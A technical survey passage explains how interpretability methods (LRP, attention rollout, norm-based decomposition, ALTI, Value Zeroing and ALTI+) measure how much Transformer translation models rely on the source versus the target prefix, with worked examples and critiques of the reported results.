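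In the model with 1 million training pairs, the source contribution falls as the translation gets longer, and it drops sharply at the end-of-sentence token. They explain that a longer prefix makes it clearer which source words to use next, while keeping the sentence fluent becomes harder. Part of the decline could also be an artefact, because each new prefix token can receive a share of the relevance, and with $\alpha = 1$ no share can be negative.

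They also measured how concentrated the scores are, using entropy:

$$H_t = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{R_t(x_i)}{R_t(\text{source})} .$$

Entropy is low when a few source tokens hold most of the relevance and high when many tokens share it. The entropy of the source scores rises until about two thirds of the translation is complete, then falls, but is very high for the last punctuation mark and the end-of-sentence token. The high values at the end make sense because deciding when to stop depends on whether the translation has covered the whole source. The entropy of the prefix scores rises with the length of the prefix, which Voita and colleagues take as a sign that the model actually uses long contexts. That inference is weak because the highest possible entropy also rises, from 0.69 for two tokens to 3.00 for twenty.

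Among the source tokens, the end-of-sentence token has by far the most influence on the translation as a whole, followed by the two tokens before it. Voita and colleagues suspect that the model uses these tokens to estimate how far away the end is or to identify the tone of the sentence. This is hard to reconcile with Ferrando and Costa-jussà's claim that closing tokens contribute almost nothing to the decoder, but the two studies measured different things. Ferrando and Costa-jussà looked at what cross-attention passes on from the closing positions, while LRP traces relevance back to the encoder's input and so also includes any effect of the end-of-sentence token on the vectors of other source words.

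### Prefixes and exposure bias

The source contribution also depends on the kind of prefix the model continues. When Voita and colleagues used the model's own translations as prefixes, the source contribution was higher and more concentrated than with human reference translations. Model translations tend to have fewer rare words, simpler syntax and a word order closer to the source, which may make it easier for the model to find the relevant source words.

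They then paired each source sentence with the beginning of an unrelated French sentence. The source contribution fell sharply at every position, even after a single wrong token, and its entropy was high and nearly constant. Voita and colleagues conclude that the model tends to start hallucinating, meaning that it produces fluent output detached from the source. They infer this from the scores and don't report whether the words the model then predicted were unrelated to the source.

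A likely cause of this behaviour is exposure bias. During ordinary training, the model sees only correct prefixes, but in use it has to continue its own output, mistakes included. It may therefore learn to trust the prefix too much. Wang and Sennrich had found in 2020 that minimum risk training, which avoids exposure bias, reduces hallucinations, but they hadn't measured reliance on the prefix. This kind of training has the model generate whole translations and minimises their expected error:

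$$\text{risk}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)} \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim P(\cdot\mid x,\theta)}\big[\Delta(y', y)\big] .$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $\Delta(y', y)$ measures how far a candidate translation $y'$ of the source $x$ is from the reference $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages this difference over the candidates, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. Voita and colleagues sampled 50 candidates per sentence, added the reference, and used negative BLEU as $\Delta$. BLEU automatically scores how many short word sequences a translation shares with the reference. The researchers applied this objective to a model already trained in the ordinary way.

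They also tried word dropout, which replaces 10% of the tokens in either the target prefix or the source with random ones during training. The table compares each variant with ordinary training.

| Training | Source contribution, model's own prefix | Source entropy, model's own prefix | Source contribution, random prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum risk training | higher | lower | higher (the highest of all) |
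| Word dropout in the prefix | higher | higher | higher |
| Word dropout in the source | about the same | higher | lower |

Minimum risk training gives better evidence than prefix dropout that exposure bias makes models rely more on the prefix. Prefix dropout reduces exposure bias, but it also makes the prefix less reliable, which alone would teach a model to use the source more. The results for source dropout suggest that this simpler effect is real, because a model trained with random words in the source learned to rely less on the source.

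### The amount of training data

Models trained on more data had higher source contributions, concentrated on fewer tokens. This was true whether Voita and colleagues used reference translations or each model's own output as prefixes. They trained every model until it stopped improving, which took about 57,000 batches for the model trained on 1 million sentence pairs, 220,000 for 2.5 million and 600,000 for the larger sets. The 1-million-pair model also used batches half the size of the others. Because the models with more data also trained for much longer, the experiment can't separate the effect of data from that of training length.

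### Stages of training

In the model trained on 1 million pairs, Voita and colleagues found that the source contribution fell at the start of training, while the scores for both source and prefix became more concentrated. The source contribution then rose while the model drew on more tokens, and later declined slightly. With 20 million pairs, training had a further slow phase in which the scores became more concentrated again.

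Most of the change came early in training. Voita and colleagues compared the distribution of scores over all tokens with the finished model's and found the two very close after about 20,000 batches, roughly a third of the way through. (*Source and Target Contributions to NMT Predictions*, Voita's own summary of the study, gives 12,000.) Scores at the beginning of the sentence changed the most.

An obvious explanation for the early dip is that the model first learns what French looks like and only later how French depends on English. In a sequel, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2021), in *Language Modeling, Lexical Translation, Reordering*, tested this by reading what models write at different points in training. They repeated the LRP measurements for English–Russian and English–German and found the same dip and recovery. The translations changed along with the scores:

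- While the source contribution was falling, the model produced common words and phrases of the target language with little regard for the source. For the first 500 training steps of the English–Russian model, every token it wrote was one of the ten most frequent.
- While the source contribution was rising, translation quality improved quickly, and the output came close to a word-by-word translation.
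- Once the source contribution had settled, quality hardly changed. BLEU rose by only 0.4 over the second half of training, from step 40,000 to step 80,000. But the word order moved steadily away from that of the source.

*NMT Training through the Lens of SMT* (Voita, 2021) shows the first of these changes with the sentence "six months of construction works, that's brutal". The English–German model first repeats the most frequent German token, then produces frequent pairs and triples of words, and then strings common phrases together. Words related to the source appear only after that.

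The slow change in word order has a practical use. Some translation models generate all words at once instead of one after another, and they learn best from simple translations produced by an ordinary model. Voita and colleagues raised such a model's BLEU score by 1.1 by training it on translations from an ordinary model that had trained for 40,000 steps instead of 200,000. The less trained model translated almost as well but kept closer to the English word order.

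The sequel also included a decoder-only Transformer, which read the source sentence, a separator token and the translation as one sequence. Both this model and a recurrent encoder-decoder model went through the same three stages. The decoder-only model translated slightly worse than the encoder-decoder Transformer, with a BLEU score of 26.8 against 28.2 for English–German, and it reordered words much less. Voita and colleagues suggest that an encoder helps with reordering because it reads the source in both directions, which would fit the later finding of Zhang and colleagues that decoder-only models improve when they can do the same. However, the evidence for shared stages comes from the models' output and doesn't include LRP scores for the decoder-only model, so it remains open whether that model's source contribution also falls and then rises.

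### Unsupervised translation

Tourni and Wijaya (2023), in *An Empirical study of Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation*, applied the same LRP method to models that learn without human translations. Such a model learns mainly by back-translation, in which it translates ordinary text into the other language and trains to recover the original from its own translation. Tourni and Wijaya compared back-translation, training on human translations, and a combination of the two, for English paired with French, Kazakh and Gujarati.

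They report that the distinct training stages appear here too, and that for French and Kazakh the source contribution again dropped at the very beginning. Back-translation was associated with a higher source contribution than training on human translations alone for French and Kazakh, but a lower one for Gujarati.

The Gujarati result is probably weak evidence about translation, because none of those models could translate. Their BLEU scores ranged from 0.4 to 2.7, compared with about 41 for the best French models, and many of their sample English translations mostly copy the Gujarati sentence. Copying requires close attention to the source, so a high source contribution doesn't show that a translation is good.

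Tourni and Wijaya also found that models with less data relied more on the source, the opposite of what Voita and colleagues had found. However, Voita and colleagues trained from scratch on at least 1 million sentence pairs, whereas Tourni and Wijaya started from pretrained language models and used as few as 22,000 pairs. Pretraining made such small amounts workable (the English–French model still reached a BLEU score of 31), and it may also have changed how the model balances source and prefix. Still, the conflict means that more data doesn't always make a model rely more on the source. Tourni and Wijaya's entropy results for French don't help to settle the matter, because the paper describes the same scores as both high in entropy and more focused, which is a contradiction.

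### How far to trust the scores

Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ makes the shares easy to read but ignores all evidence against a prediction. If the third input in the example were −3.9 instead of −1, the neuron's value would fall from 3 to 0.1, yet the shares would still be 0.75, 0.25 and 0. A source word can also support a prediction by switching off a neuron that would have opposed it. The rule passes no relevance through such neurons, so the word gets no credit for this. Negations and words like "only" may often work this way, since they rule something out.

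Voita and colleagues considered giving positive and negative evidence equal weight, but rejected this setting because the patterns in heat maps of the scores didn't seem reasonable. The example with three inputs suggests why, since equal weights give half of the relevance to the only input that pushed the other way. But judging whether scores look reasonable tests their plausibility, not their faithfulness. The researchers also don't report whether their findings hold under other settings.

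The dropout experiments offer some support for the method. Training with random words in the prefix should make a model rely more on the source, and training with random words in the source should make it rely less. When the models were given random prefixes, the scores changed as expected in both cases. This is reasonable evidence that the scores can detect a difference between two models, but it doesn't show that a source contribution of 60% is correct, or that the scores for individual words are correct.

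Voita warns that LRP can be inaccurate for individual predictions and can underestimate small contributions, so the study reports only averages over many sentences. She also does not say how large the source contribution usually is, only how it changes between models, prefixes and stages of training. This rules out the most obvious use of the method, which is checking whether the model ignored the source in one suspicious translation.

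## Tracking how tokens mix across layers: from attention rollout to ALTI

Unlike LRP, ALTI+ works forwards from the input tokens, and it has been used to score individual predictions. It extends ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), which builds on a simpler method, attention rollout.

### Why attention has to be traced back

After the first layer of an encoder, the vector at each position mixes information from several tokens. In "Der Hund bellt.", the vector at "bellt" also contains information from "Hund". If the second layer attends strongly to that position, the attention weight can't show whether the layer is using information from the verb or the noun.

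Abnar and Zuidema (2020) show in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* how quickly this becomes a problem. They trained a six-layer Transformer encoder to read the start of an English sentence and predict whether the verb would be singular or plural, which it did with 96% accuracy. They then replaced each input token in turn with an "unknown word" token and recorded how the probability of the correct answer changed. In the first layer, ranking the tokens by attention agreed fairly well with ranking them by this effect, with a rank correlation of 0.69 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). In the five layers above, the correlation was between −0.11 and 0.29.

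### Attention rollout

Attention rollout, the remedy that Abnar and Zuidema proposed, treats an attention weight as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another. It averages the weights over a layer's heads to get a matrix $\mathbf{W}^{(l)}$, in which row $i$ shows what position $i$ takes from every position. To include the residual connection, rollout adds the identity matrix $\mathbf{I}$ and rescales the result so that each row sums to one:

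$$\mathbf{A}^{(l)} = 0.5\,\mathbf{W}^{(l)} + 0.5\,\mathbf{I} .$$

Suppose a two-layer encoder reads only "Hund" and "bellt", in that order, and these matrices are

$$\mathbf{A}^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathbf{A}^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Information from "Hund" can reach the final vector of "bellt" along two paths. It can stay at its own position in the first layer and cross over in the second, which gives $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$. Or it can cross over in the first layer and stay there, which gives $0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.24$. The total is 0.42, more than twice the 0.2 in the second layer's matrix. Multiplying along each path and adding up the paths is the same as multiplying the matrices, so for $L$ layers the rollout is

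$$\mathbf{R} = \mathbf{A}^{(L)}\,\mathbf{A}^{(L-1)} \cdots \mathbf{A}^{(1)} .$$

In the agreement model, rollout raised the top layer's correlation with the blank-out scores from 0.29 to 0.71, though the first layer's raw attention already reached 0.69. Abnar and Zuidema also tried attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and finds the largest possible flow. It did about as well in the top layer (0.70), but its computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout. On a sentiment classifier, neither method correlated with gradient scores much better than raw attention did, and all the correlations were below 0.15.

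*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that Abnar and Zuidema compared their methods only with raw attention and did not use a benchmark whose correct answers are independent of the model. Abnar and Zuidema note that they studied only encoders, and caution that a decoder's mask would bias rollout towards the first tokens.

The multiplication has a side effect of its own. In the example, the rows for "Hund" and "bellt" are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7) after one layer, but (0.75, 0.25) and (0.42, 0.58) after two, so they have become more alike. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total difference between any two rows:

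$$\kappa(\mathbf{R}) = \frac{1}{2}\max_{i,k} \sum_j |R_{ij} - R_{kj}| .$$

Here it falls from 0.6 to 0.33. When it is close to zero, every position gets almost the same scores, and rollout can no longer distinguish the inputs used for "bellt" from those used for "Hund". In Transformers trained to predict a person's age from metabolic measurements, Biccari and colleagues found that the rows became more alike with depth. They point out that this pattern alone isn't evidence that a model has learned anything.

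### From attention weights to vectors

Rollout relies on the attention weight and on a fixed half for the residual connection, and neither is a measurement of what a token contributes. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, replaced the first. Attention adds up one vector per token,

$$F_i(\boldsymbol{x}_j) = \sum_h \mathbf{W}_O^h\, \alpha_{i,j}^h\, \mathbf{W}_V^h \boldsymbol{x}_j ,$$

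so they took the length, or norm, of that vector as token $j$'s contribution to position $i$. With a single head, a weight of 0.8 on a transformed vector of length 0.1 contributes only 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on one of length 3 contributes 0.6.

Cases like the first are common. BERT, a widely used encoder-only language model, gives much of its attention to the token that separates two passages. On 992 extracts from Wikipedia, Kobayashi and colleagues found that this token contributed little, because its vectors tended to be short where its weights were high (a rank correlation of −0.69). For ordinary words, vector length and weight were almost uncorrelated (−0.06). BERT also had shorter vectors for frequent words.

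They found the same cancellation for the end-of-sentence token in a German–English translation model, which supports Ferrando and Costa-jussà's claim that the decoder gets almost nothing from that token. Using norms instead of weights also lowered the best layer's alignment error rate (AER). It fell by 6.3 points to 41.4% for the word about to be predicted, and by 4.8 points to 25.0% for the latest input word.

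In a second study, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the decomposition to the rest of the attention block. The residual connection is already a sum. Layer normalisation subtracts a mean, which one can do separately for each part of a sum, and then divides by a standard deviation. If every part is divided by the standard deviation $s$ of the complete sum, the parts still add up exactly:

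$$\mathrm{LN}\Big(\sum_j \boldsymbol{u}_j\Big) = \sum_j L(\boldsymbol{u}_j) + \boldsymbol{\beta}, \qquad L(\boldsymbol{u}_j) = \frac{\boldsymbol{u}_j - m(\boldsymbol{u}_j)}{s\big(\sum_k \boldsymbol{u}_k\big)} \odot \boldsymbol{\gamma} .$$

Here $m$ is the mean of a vector's components, $\odot$ multiplies component by component, and $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$ and $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ are the learned scale and offset. For example, with a scale of 1 and no offset, the parts (4, 1) and (2, 1) add up to (6, 2). This sum has mean 4 and standard deviation 2, so it normalises to (1, −1). The parts become (0.75, −0.75) and (0.25, −0.25), which add up to the same vector. This decomposition is a clear improvement on the Taylor expansion in LRP, whose terms don't add up to the normalised vector. But it treats $s$ as fixed, although every token affects it.

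With this decomposition, Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much of a position's new vector comes from other positions. They divided the norm of the other tokens' combined contribution by the sum of that norm and the norm of the token's own contribution, including its residual. This ratio averaged 18.8% in BERT, whereas rollout's matrices imply 48.6%. The difference compounds over layers. If each of BERT's 12 layers mixed at the average rate, the path that stays at a token's own position would keep about 8% of its information with the measured average and 0.03% with rollout's. The measured ratio ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%, so no fixed value could replace rollout's half.

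### How ALTI measures a contribution

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, keep this decomposition but reject the norm as a measure. In their notation, the output of the attention block at position $i$ is

$$\widetilde{\boldsymbol{x}}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{J} T_i(\boldsymbol{x}_j) + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}, \qquad
T_i(\boldsymbol{x}_j) = \begin{cases} L\big(F_i(\boldsymbol{x}_j)\big) & j \neq i \\ L\big(F_i(\boldsymbol{x}_j) + \boldsymbol{x}_i\big) & j = i \end{cases}$$

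where $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ collects the constants. The residual belongs to the token's own term, so the model's actual vectors determine its weight.

A norm ignores direction, and a long vector may point away from the output it is supposed to explain. The usual Euclidean norm also squares each component, which lets a few abnormally large components dominate, and Transformers are known to have such components. ALTI therefore measures how close each vector is to the output, using the Manhattan distance, which adds up absolute differences:

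$$d_{i,j} = \big\|\widetilde{\boldsymbol{x}}_i - T_i(\boldsymbol{x}_j)\big\|_1 .$$

It subtracts this distance from the output's own length, sets negative results to zero, and divides by the total:

$$c_{i,j} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \|\widetilde{\boldsymbol{x}}_i\|_1 - d_{i,j}\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\; \|\widetilde{\boldsymbol{x}}_i\|_1 - d_{i,k}\big)} .$$

The table gives two small worked examples without constants, one where both vectors point roughly the same way and one where they oppose each other.

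| | (3, 1) and (1, 0) | (3, 1) and (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Output vector | (4, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Manhattan length of the output | 5 | 3 |
| Distances from the output | 1 and 4 | 1 and 4 |
| Length minus distance | 4 and 1 | 2 and −1 |
| ALTI contributions | 0.8 and 0.2 | 1 and 0 |
| Shares by Euclidean norm | 0.76 and 0.24 | 0.76 and 0.24 |

The norm gives the same shares in both cases, because (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are equally long. ALTI distinguishes the two cases, but it gives (−1, 0) a score of zero, the same as a token that added nothing, even though that vector reduced the first component of the output from 3 to 2. Like LRP at $\alpha = 1$, ALTI can't show evidence against an output. When vectors oppose each other more strongly, the formula can fail. For example, (3, 1) and (−2, 0) add up to (1, 1), so both differences are zero or negative and the formula divides zero by zero. Vectors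 with hundreds of components are unlikely to cancel so neatly, but scores based on heavy cancellation deserve some suspicion.

The last step is rollout with the contribution matrices $\mathbf{C}$ in place of attention:

$$\mathbf{R} = \mathbf{C}^{(L)}\,\mathbf{C}^{(L-1)} \cdots \mathbf{C}^{(1)} .$$

The rows of these matrices also sum to one, so they too can become more alike with depth, but they seem to stay distinct in translation encoders. Ferrando and colleagues found that the token at the same position supplied 41% of the final encoder vector in a six-layer German–English model, and over 47% in a multilingual model with 12 encoder layers. If all rows were the same, that share would average only 5% for a sentence of 20 tokens. An earlier gradient-based study of another encoder had put this share at around 10%, yet the researchers could still identify the original token from the final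 vector 93% of the time. The ALTI figures are easier to reconcile with that identification rate.

### How well ALTI explains classifiers

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà tested ALTI on BERT and two related encoders, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. The models classified the sentiment of film and business reviews, or predicted whether a hidden verb was singular or plural. For each method, the researchers ranked the input tokens by importance and calculated two scores:

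$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k\in B}\big(f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x}\setminus\mathbf{r}_k)\big), \qquad
\text{sufficiency} = \frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k\in B}\big(f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{r}_k)\big) .$$

Here $f$ is the probability of the predicted class, $\mathbf{r}_k$ is the top $k$ per cent of tokens, and $B$ is the set {0, 5, 10, 20, 50}. Comprehensiveness is high if removing the top tokens lowers the probability a lot. Sufficiency is low if those tokens alone preserve the prediction. The table gives comprehensiveness and then sufficiency for BERT. SST-2 contains short film reviews and IMDB contains long ones. GlobEnc is a competing method that applies rollout to the norms of Kobayashi and colleagues.

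| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.074 / 0.270 | 0.090 / 0.185 | 0.076 / 0.102 | 0.108 / 0.292 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 / 0.125 | 0.207 / 0.117 | 0.118 / 0.053 | 0.251 / 0.178 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.223 / 0.084 | 0.214 / 0.060 | 0.111 / 0.024 | 0.315 / 0.171 |
| ALTI | 0.317 / 0.044 | 0.308 / 0.031 | 0.255 / 0.022 | 0.372 / 0.088 |

ALTI also led on the other two models. Its advantage in comprehensiveness was largest on Yelp, but that result is the least certain because the paper reports both 0.255 and 0.221 for what appears to be the same test. Even the lower figure is well above the other methods' scores. A second version of Integrated Gradients tied with ALTI on Yelp sufficiency.

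With rollout and the Euclidean norm held constant, switching from the length of each vector to its distance from the output raised BERT's comprehensiveness on SST-2 from 0.134 to 0.300. Switching from Euclidean to Manhattan distance added only 0.017, although it helped RoBERTa more (0.230 to 0.269). So direction matters much more than the choice of norm, at least for BERT.

Ferrando and colleagues also fine-tuned ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights, and compared which tokens each method ranked in the top quarter. ALTI's rankings agreed more across the models than the gradient methods' rankings did. This agreement, which they call robustness, is weak evidence of faithfulness. A method that always picked the first few tokens would agree perfectly across models, and models with the same predictions may still reach them in different ways.

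The deletion results are stronger, but they come from classifiers, and none of the tests involved choosing a word from a large vocabulary. ALTI also stops at the last layer's vector, before the classifier on top, so it gives the same scores for "positive" and "negative".

### Feed-forward blocks and fixed attention

ALTI covers the attention block of each layer but skips the feed-forward block. A feed-forward block can't bring in information from another position, but it can amplify or erase what attention has just brought in. Suppose attention gives "Hund" a 30% share of the vector at "bellt", and the feed-forward block then removes most of that information. ALTI would still pass 30% on to the next layer. Ferrando and colleagues tested adding the layer normalisation that follows the feed-forward block and found a negligible effect, but this test didn't measure the effect of the block itself.

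*Information Flow Routes* (2024) applies ALTI's closeness formula to feed-forward blocks as well as attention, but only for individual connections, without multiplying contributions through the model. This can measure how much a block's output adds to a vector, but not which input tokens were responsible for that output.

A second objection is that all of these decompositions take the attention weights $\alpha_{i,j}$ as given, although a softmax makes every weight depend on every token. For example, if the separator token in BERT has a weight of 0.8 and a vector close to zero, both the norm and ALTI give it almost no contribution. Yet removing it from the softmax would make all the other weights five times as large. The token strongly affects the result by reducing the other weights, but its score does not include this effect.

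### Value Zeroing

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) answers the first objection with a method called Value Zeroing, which runs the whole layer instead of taking it apart. To measure what token $j$ contributes to position $i$, it sets $j$'s value vector, $\mathbf{W}_V^h\boldsymbol{x}_j$ plus any constant, to zero in every head. The queries, keys and attention weights stay as they were. The rest of the layer then runs normally, including the feed-forward block, and the score is the cosine distance between the changed output $\boldsymbol{o}_i^{\neg j}$ and the original $\boldsymbol{o}_i$:

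$$C_{i,j} = 1 - \cos\big(\boldsymbol{o}_i^{\neg j},\, \boldsymbol{o}_i\big) .$$

After rescaling, each row sums to one, and rollout can combine the layers as before.

If we ignore everything but the sum, this method would give (−1, 0) in the table's second case a share of about 0.005. The share is above zero because removing the vector changes the output's direction. The method still can't show whether a token supported or opposed the output, since a distance has no sign.

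The second objection remains. Value Zeroing holds attention fixed because deleting a token from the layer's input would change the queries and keys, and the comparison would then be with a different attention pattern. This is sensible for measuring mixing within a layer, but it means that Value Zeroing also misses the effect of a token that only redirects attention. It leaves the residual connection intact too, so, unlike in ALTI, a token's score for its own position doesn't include what the residual carries forward.

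Value Zeroing was tested on sentences in which a single word determines the right answer. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, "pictures" requires "do" rather than "does". The verb was hidden, and the test measured how much of each method's score fell on "pictures". The dataset had 4,276 such examples, half of them reserved for testing, and BERT got 96% right before fine-tuning and 99% after. Value Zeroing put more weight on the decisive word than the other measures of mixing did, in every layer. Raw attention did worse than random scores.

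They then trained classifiers to read singular or plural from the vector at the hidden word, layer by layer. The classifiers should do better at layers that draw on the decisive word. Across the layers of the original BERT, the weight Value Zeroing put on the decisive word correlated at 0.65 with the classifiers' success, compared with 0.52 for the norms of the attention vectors and −0.01 for ALTI without rollout. This is a fair criticism of ALTI's scores for single layers, but its designers intended those scores to be multiplied across layers.

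The third test used rollout for all the measures of mixing and compared them with blank-out scores:

| Method | Original BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Norms, attention only | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Norms with residual and layer normalisation | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Value Zeroing ranks first, but its correlation of 0.31 is still weak, and the test may favour it. Value Zeroing and blank-out both work by removing something, and Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà cite evidence that deletion-based tests favour methods that also perturb the input. The figures for attention weights are perhaps more informative, because rollout had reached 0.71 on a similar task in the small model of Abnar and Zuidema, and that result evidently didn't carry over to BERT.

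*Listening or Reading?* (2025) later used Value Zeroing to study how much a model that translates speech with the help of a transcript relies on each input. For each layer, it adds up the scores of the speech tokens, the transcript and the translation so far, then averages each total over the output tokens. The three shares sum to one, apart from a small portion for special tokens, so they serve the same purpose as a source contribution, although each describes a single layer rather than the whole model.

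## ALTI+ for encoder-decoder translation models

ALTI uses rollout, which multiplies the matrices of a single stack of layers. It can therefore score an encoder but not a whole translation model, because every decoder layer also takes input from the encoder. ALTI+ adds the steps needed to cover both. Ferrando and colleagues describe it as the first rollout-based method for sequence-to-sequence models.

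### Splitting a decoder layer

ALTI's decomposition applies to the decoder's self-attention almost unchanged. At the position where the model predicts "barks", the residual connection carries the vector of the latest input, "dog", so ALTI+ counts it toward the contribution of "dog". Suppose the resulting contributions are 0.1 for the start token, 0.2 for "The" and 0.7 for "dog".

Cross-attention is harder because its residual connection, $\widetilde{\boldsymbol{y}}_t^s$, comes from a different sequence than its other inputs. The residual doesn't belong to any source position, so ALTI+ gives it a term of its own. With $F_t(\boldsymbol{e}_j)$ for the vector that cross-attention adds from source position $j$, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ again for the constants, the output of the block splits into

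$$\widetilde{\boldsymbol{y}}_t = \sum_{j=1}^{J} T_t(\boldsymbol{e}_j) + T_t(\widetilde{\boldsymbol{y}}_t^s) + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}, \qquad T_t(\boldsymbol{e}_j) = L\big(F_t(\boldsymbol{e}_j)\big), \qquad T_t(\widetilde{\boldsymbol{y}}_t^s) = L\big(\widetilde{\boldsymbol{y}}_t^s\big).$$

ALTI's distance formula then turns these $J+1$ vectors into $J+1$ contributions that sum to one. Suppose the five source positions of "Der Hund bellt." get a total of 0.40 and the residual gets 0.60. ALTI+ divides the 0.60 in the proportions it found for self-attention, which gives 0.06 to the start token, 0.12 to "The" and 0.42 to "dog". Each decoder layer then has one set of contributions that covers both source and prefix.

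### Combining the layers

These contributions still refer to positions within the model, and the vectors at those positions already mix several tokens. ALTI+ traces them back to the input tokens with three kinds of matrix. $\mathbf{E}$ is ALTI's matrix for the whole encoder, $\mathbf{S}^{(l)}$ holds the contributions of the encoder's output positions to decoder layer $l$, and $\mathbf{P}^{(l)}$ holds those of the prefix positions. The scores of the source tokens are

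$$\mathbf{R}_{\text{source}}^{(1)} = \mathbf{S}^{(1)}\mathbf{E}, \qquad \mathbf{R}_{\text{source}}^{(l)} = \mathbf{P}^{(l)}\,\mathbf{R}_{\text{source}}^{(l-1)} + \mathbf{S}^{(l)}\mathbf{E} .$$

The term $\mathbf{S}^{(l)}\mathbf{E}$ covers what layer $l$ reads directly from the encoder. The other term covers source information that lower layers have already mixed into the decoder's vectors. Prefix tokens enter only at the bottom of the decoder, so their scores are a simple product:

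$$\mathbf{R}_{\text{prefix}} = \mathbf{P}^{(L)}\,\mathbf{P}^{(L-1)} \cdots \mathbf{P}^{(1)} .$$

As a small example, take the source "Hund bellt" and the translation "dog barks". The encoder matrix is the two-layer rollout result from the previous section, and both decoder layers have the same invented contributions:

$$\mathbf{E} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.42 & 0.58 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad
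\mathbf{S} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad
\mathbf{P} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The first row of $\mathbf{S}$ and $\mathbf{P}$ is for the position that predicts "dog", and the second is for the position that predicts "barks". The zero comes from the mask. After the first layer, the source scores are (0.267, 0.133) for "dog" and (0.201, 0.199) for "barks".

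$$0.2\,(0.267,\ 0.133) + 0.4\,(0.201,\ 0.199) + (0.201,\ 0.199) \approx (0.335,\ 0.305).$$

The prefix scores for "barks" are 0.20 for the start token and 0.16 for "dog". All four scores add up to one because the corresponding rows of $\mathbf{S}$ and $\mathbf{P}$ together sum to one, as does each row of $\mathbf{E}$.

The source contribution to "barks" is therefore 0.64. Cross-attention took three times as much from the position of "bellt" as from that of "Hund", but "Hund" scores slightly higher because the encoder had already mixed a lot of "Hund" into the vector at "bellt".

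ALTI+ scores include the start token in the prefix, while the LRP scores of Voita and colleagues leave it out. ALTI+ therefore measures the source contribution to the first word, which is 100% by definition in the LRP scores.

### Source contribution and depth

In the example, both decoder layers take 0.4 from the source, but the total is 0.64. The second layer takes its own 0.4, and the remaining 0.6 comes from vectors that are already 40% source, which adds $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. If every layer takes a share $s$, then $L$ layers give

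$$R_L(\text{source}) = 1 - (1-s)^L ,$$

or $1 - 0.6^L$ when $s$ is 0.4. The source gets a new contribution at every layer, while the prefix has to survive all of them.

| Share taken by each layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 6 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.998 |

The layers of a real model don't all take the same share from the source, but the table shows why source contributions are hard to compare between models with different numbers of decoder layers. A 12-layer model can have a much higher total source contribution than a 3-layer model even if each of its layers takes no more from the source.

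*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) compares M2M, which translates directly between any two of 100 languages, with SMaLL100, a small model trained to imitate the largest M2M. SMaLL100 had consistently higher source contributions, although it has three decoder layers and the M2M models have 12. Depth can't explain this, because having fewer layers should lower the total source contribution. A total of 0.6, for example, would require about 0.26 per layer in SMaLL100 and about 0.07 in M2M.

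The study suggests that the shallow decoder makes SMaLL100 depend more on the encoder. This may be right, but the two models also put the token that names the target language in different places. SMaLL100 puts it on the encoder side, where ALTI+ counts it as part of the source, so its placement may explain some of the difference. The models also differ in their training data, which for SMaLL100 was spread evenly over language pairs.

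Confusing the source contribution in one layer with the total can also affect how a model is built. Alastruey, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2024), in *Unveiling the Role of Pretraining in Direct Speech Translation*, measured a source contribution of about 65% in a text translation model and in a speech translation model whose encoder had been pretrained on speech recognition. They found a lower source contribution in a speech model trained from scratch. To raise it, they changed each decoder layer to normalise the cross-attention output and the residual, then add them with weights of 0.65 and 0.35.

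But 65% was the total for the whole decoder. If the weights roughly match ALTI+ contributions, six layers at 0.65 give a total of 99.8%, and a total of 65% would need only about 0.16 per layer. The change still raised the English–German BLEU score from 20.4 to 22.2, close to the pretrained model's 22.4. Equal weights for the two parts gave 21.6. These results support a stronger link to the source in speech models, but they don't show that 65% is the best proportion.

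### Source contribution during training

Comparing checkpoints of the same model avoids the problem of depth. Alastruey and colleagues did this with ALTI+ to check what Voita and colleagues had found with LRP. The source contribution in their text translation model followed the same pattern. It fell, rose and then levelled off after about 6,000 updates. LRP and ALTI+ assign contributions within a layer very differently, so the early dip is unlikely to be an artefact of one method.

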